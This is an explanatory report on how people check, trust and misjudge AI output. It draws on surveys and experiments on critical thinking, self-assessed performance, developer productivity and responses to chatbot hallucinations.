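| Never gives way | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Gives way mostly when it was wrong | 80% | 10% | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| Often drops its answer but seldom finds a better one | 5% | 50% | 31.7 | 21.3 |

If the AI always accepts objections, the random user nearly doubles the number of errors, while the selective user halves it. An AI that distinguishes good objections from bad ones prevents most of the errors the random user would add, but it helps the selective user little because that user already makes few mistaken objections. If the AI never accepts objections, the selective user's objections are just as accurate but have no effect.

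The last row is closest to what Tran found for objections that don't include an answer. In that row, even the selective user ends up with slightly more errors than at the start, despite being right in 14 of 18 objections. If providing a source that contains the answer raises the chance of a correction from 5% to 70%, this user ends up with 12.2 errors instead of 21.3.

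## What users believe about their own checking

How much people check an AI's work depends partly on how reliable they think the AI is and how well they think they could spot a mistake. Researchers can ask people about both beliefs, and about checks that leave no trace in a chat, such as a call to a colleague. But people can be wrong about how well they check, so the most useful studies compare what people believed with what happened.

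### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks.

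A regression related the yes-or-no answers to these ratings, controlling for the type of task and for participants' age, gender, occupation, general trust in AI and tendency to reflect on their work. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reported critical thinking (coefficient −0.69). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of participants' confidence in their own ability (0.26) and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output (0.31). The statistical evidence is much stronger for the first result than for the other two.

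Experience could raise all three ratings. A run of good answers makes people more confident in the AI, and another year in the job makes them better at the work, or at least more confident in themselves. They may also become more confident in their ability to evaluate AI output as they remember more mistakes they caught. The table applies the three coefficients to a task that starts with a 59% chance of critical thinking, using invented changes in confidence.

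| What experience does | Confidence in the AI | Confidence in oneself | Confidence in evaluating | Chance of reported critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises everything equally | +1 | +1 | +1 | 56% |
| Raises confidence in the AI most | +2 | +1 | +1 | 39% |
| Leaves confidence in the AI unchanged | 0 | +1 | +1 | 72% |
| Replaces confidence in oneself with confidence in the AI | +1 | −1 | 0 | 36% |

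The survey therefore fits both accounts of the skilled user, depending on which kind of confidence grows faster. Lee and colleagues didn't include how long participants had used AI in their model, so it can't show which grows faster. They also compared different tasks and people at a single point in time, and say their analysis doesn't establish causation.

General trust in AI made no difference to the odds after accounting for users' confidence in the AI on the particular task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task ratings already capture any effect of trust. If so, it would be more useful to ask whether heavy users become more confident in AI on tasks it does badly than whether they trust it more in general.

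Less critical thinking can also be reasonable on tasks where the AI seldom fails. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do this easily, and didn't give it much thought. The survey didn't record whether the output was right, so it can't distinguish justified confidence from overtrust.

"Critical thinking" also covers more than looking for errors. In written answers, 114 participants described comparing output with outside sources or their own knowledge, but 45 described adjusting its style and 30 described writing or revising prompts. Someone who spent an hour perfecting the prompt for a market analysis and never checked a figure could truthfully report thinking critically. Similarly, in Anthropic's logs, people who asked for a document or program gave more detailed instructions but questioned the result less.

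Participants gave reasons for not thinking critically that no log would contain. The most common was trust in the AI or reliance on it, which 83 participants mentioned. Difficulties in inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough, were described by 58. The task seemed too trivial to 55, and 44 had no time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. A reminder to be sceptical might help some of those who trusted or relied on the AI, but it wouldn't give people more time or teach them the subject.

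Participants also compared the effort of evaluating and quality checking with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where the question applied, and more in 16%. The more confident they were in the AI, the less effort they reported. They may have found checking easier or done less of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

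### AI literacy and overestimated scores

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to ask people how well they did and then mark their work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering it. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of people without AI averaged 9.5.

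The highest score was 16, which 22 participants achieved. The average participant therefore claimed a better score than anyone achieved. Participants had predicted 16.0 on average before they started, so working through the problems did not correct their overestimate.

Fernandes and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. One was the gap between the estimated and actual number of correct answers. The other used a slider on which participants rated their confidence after each problem, from "unsure" to "certain". From these ratings, the researchers calculated how well each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones:

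$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in a right answer} > \text{confidence in a wrong answer})$$

The AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong answer of their own, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means the person was always surer of the right answers. The average was 0.62. On the 100-point slider, participants' confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

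A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who correctly guesses that 13 of their 20 answers are right may not know which 13. Someone who thinks all 20 are right may still feel least sure about the seven wrong ones. The second person has a worse estimate but is better placed to catch errors, because rechecking the answers they feel least sure about would lead them to the wrong ones.

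In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. The 245 people with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and the 207 people without AI by 3.9. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Using AI raised scores, but these results don't suggest that it made people worse at judging their own performance.

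The finding about AI literacy comes from a 31-item questionnaire in which participants who had AI rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to apply it in practice. The table gives the correlations, with statistically significant ones in bold.

| Self-rated AI literacy | With overestimation: Study 1 | With overestimation: Study 2 | With AUC: Study 1 | With AUC: Study 2 |
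|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | **0.21** | **0.20** | −0.10 | **−0.21** |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | **0.14** | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | **−0.15** |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people with higher AI literacy assess themselves less accurately, but the effect is small and holds mainly for technical understanding. In the first study, a person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their performance by about 0.8 problems more than the average participant. Practical application, the scale closest to AI fluency, had no clear relationship with overestimation in either study.

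The literacy scores are also self-ratings, which the researchers list as a limitation. As mentioned earlier, self-rated AI skill hardly correlates with tested skill. Someone who tends to overrate themselves will probably claim both to understand AI and to have scored well on the test. That tendency could produce a correlation of 0.2 even if knowing about AI had no effect on judgement. A real test of AI knowledge would help to settle this, as would giving the questionnaire to the group without AI. If people in that group who rate their AI knowledge highly also overestimate their scores, AI isn't the cause of the overestimation.

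The scores give a rough indication of whether AI literacy affects how well people catch errors. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on the same problems, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored about that. To do reliably better, participants had to spot its mistakes and find the right answers. On average they scored slightly lower than ChatGPT, so any errors they corrected didn't make up for the points they lost in other ways, such as by overruling right answers. None of the three literacy scales correlated significantly with the score in either study, so the more literate participants were apparently no better or worse at catching and correcting errors.

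That is weak evidence, because a final score combines errors caught with correct answers wrongly rejected. Fernandes and colleagues logged the chats and released their data, so researchers could calculate each person's catch rate and false-alarm rate by comparing ChatGPT's answer to each problem with the participant's submitted answer.

The AUC results bear more directly on catching errors than the estimates do, because people who doubt an answer have a reason to check it. In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first study, the correlation was half as large and could easily be due to chance. Each person's AUC is also noisy because it is based on only 20 answers. The result justifies testing whether technical knowledge makes people too comfortable with wrong answers, but it doesn't establish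 that it does.

People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, people predicted their scores on a final six-question test, and every group's predictions were too low on average. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and the group with AI and no extra support by 0.53, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

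### When self-reports had the wrong sign

The best-known mismatch between users' beliefs and their results comes from a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 coding tasks. According to Dubach (2026), the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

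This result is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. METR began a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

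METR doesn't consider these estimates reliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). The experiment probably understated AI's benefit because of which developers and tasks were missing from it. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by late 2025, so a developer who made the same claim then may well have been right.

The original trial still shows that people can work with a tool for hours and misjudge whether it helps them. Developers can time a task, but a missed error usually leaves nothing to measure, so there is little reason to expect people to judge their error-catching better than their speed.

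People may also change their answers because of what they have read about self-reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. Similarly, a long-time user who has read about overtrust might claim to check more, or admit to checking less, without behaving differently from a newcomer.

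### Trust and checking in large surveys

More than 49,000 developers responded to the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. Tech.co's *Survey* reports a similar drop in trust, but from 43% to 33%.

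Tech.co reports that developers trust AI less as they gain experience with it. If true, that would contradict the missed-error account, under which trust should grow with use. But the comparison is between all respondents in one year and all respondents in the next, so it doesn't show that any individual lost trust. Sceptical newcomers to AI could have lowered the average, though probably not enough to explain the whole drop. If 76% of developers were already using AI or planning to, and 40% of them trusted it, adding another 8% of developers who all distrusted it would have reduced trust only to about 36%.

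According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 20% of the veteran developers in the survey highly distrust the accuracy of AI tools. Only 3% strongly trust it, the same share as among all respondents. The veterans' experience is in programming, so it is closer to subject knowledge than to experience with AI. They may distrust AI because they notice more of the errors in its code, which would fit the experiments where knowledge helped people resist wrong advice. They may also be more invested in doing things by hand.

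Stated distrust doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that developers were using AI more while trusting it less. The survey ran in May and June 2025, midway through the period when the GitHub reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study were approving more of the changes that AI agents submitted. The two groups are different people, but a developer could easily say in a survey that AI code is unreliable and then approve it when busy.

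Surveys about checking give very different numbers depending on the question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without verifying it. In the paper's own survey, only 11% of users said they never verify what the AI tells them, while 51% said they sometimes do, selectively, and 38% said they always do. These figures are compatible because users who check selectively also rely on unchecked output some of the time. Together with those who never check, they make up 62%, close to the KPMG figure.

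Neither figure measures whether people check the right things. The 66% would include both someone who verifies every drug dose but no recipes and someone who does the reverse. The figures also don't separate new users from long-standing ones.

### After meeting a false answer

Ryser and colleagues ran a written online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25 to study how people's trust changes when a chatbot gives them false information. About two-thirds of the users said they had experienced such errors. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant loss.

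Some of that loss happened during the survey, which included an example of a false answer. At least two participants hadn't known that chatbots make things up, and one wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer they had ever received. They had already been using the AI, so use alone had not taught them to be careful.

Among participants, 11% said they consciously adjust their trust to the situation, and 25% said that whether they check an answer depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake could be. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. This rule is sensible, and it partly addresses the worry about ambition because this user checks more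 outside their own field. However, people in Lee and colleagues' survey reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were less confident in their own ability, so this user may not be typical.

Other participants said that they verify an answer only if it seems wrong or unclear. This catches clumsy errors but leaves the most convincing ones unchecked. It also misleads people about their own skill, because they often find errors in the answers they check, which feels like evidence that their instincts are good.

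Ryser and colleagues argue that users become more AI-literate each time they trust an answer and see how it turns out. They surveyed participants only once, so their data can't show such a change. They asked how often participants used AI but didn't compare frequent users with occasional ones. They have published the anonymised responses, so others could check whether the 36% who used AI every day verify more than the rest. Even if they do, daily users may have already differed from the others before they started using AI.

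### Habits people can report and errors they can't

People are a good source on what they intend to do and what they do outside the chat. In Lee and colleagues' survey, a nurse had ChatGPT write a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines. Her chat log alone could look like passive acceptance. Another participant didn't verify marketing copy because teammates did. These answers support the idea that some of the checking that seems missing from usage logs happens elsewhere, but they don't show how much.

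Users' reports of their checking habits may be inaccurate. Several of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verify the AI's output, but also admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically. They may not have considered that a summary could be wrong. The share of users who check everything is therefore probably lower than the 38% who claimed to.

Survey respondents can't report errors they never noticed. Of the users Ryser and colleagues studied, 18% said they had never experienced a false answer. Some of them may have used AI only for safe tasks, such as shortening their own text, and others may have believed everything they read. Another 14% weren't sure, which may have been the more accurate answer for many of the 18% too. More than half of the employees in the KPMG study reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much, though they could report only mistakes that had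 been discovered.

Suppose one user catches 8 of the 10 errors she meets in a year, and another catches 8 of 40. Both remember eight catches, and unless they later discover some of the errors they missed, both could believe they catch nearly everything. Each year of use adds more catches to remember, so their confidence in evaluating AI output can grow even if they never get better at it.

Researchers could measure how well users judge their own checking by planting errors in AI output and asking participants afterwards how many they think they missed. Comparing newcomers with long-standing users would show whether experience makes people better at catching errors or only more confident that they catch them.
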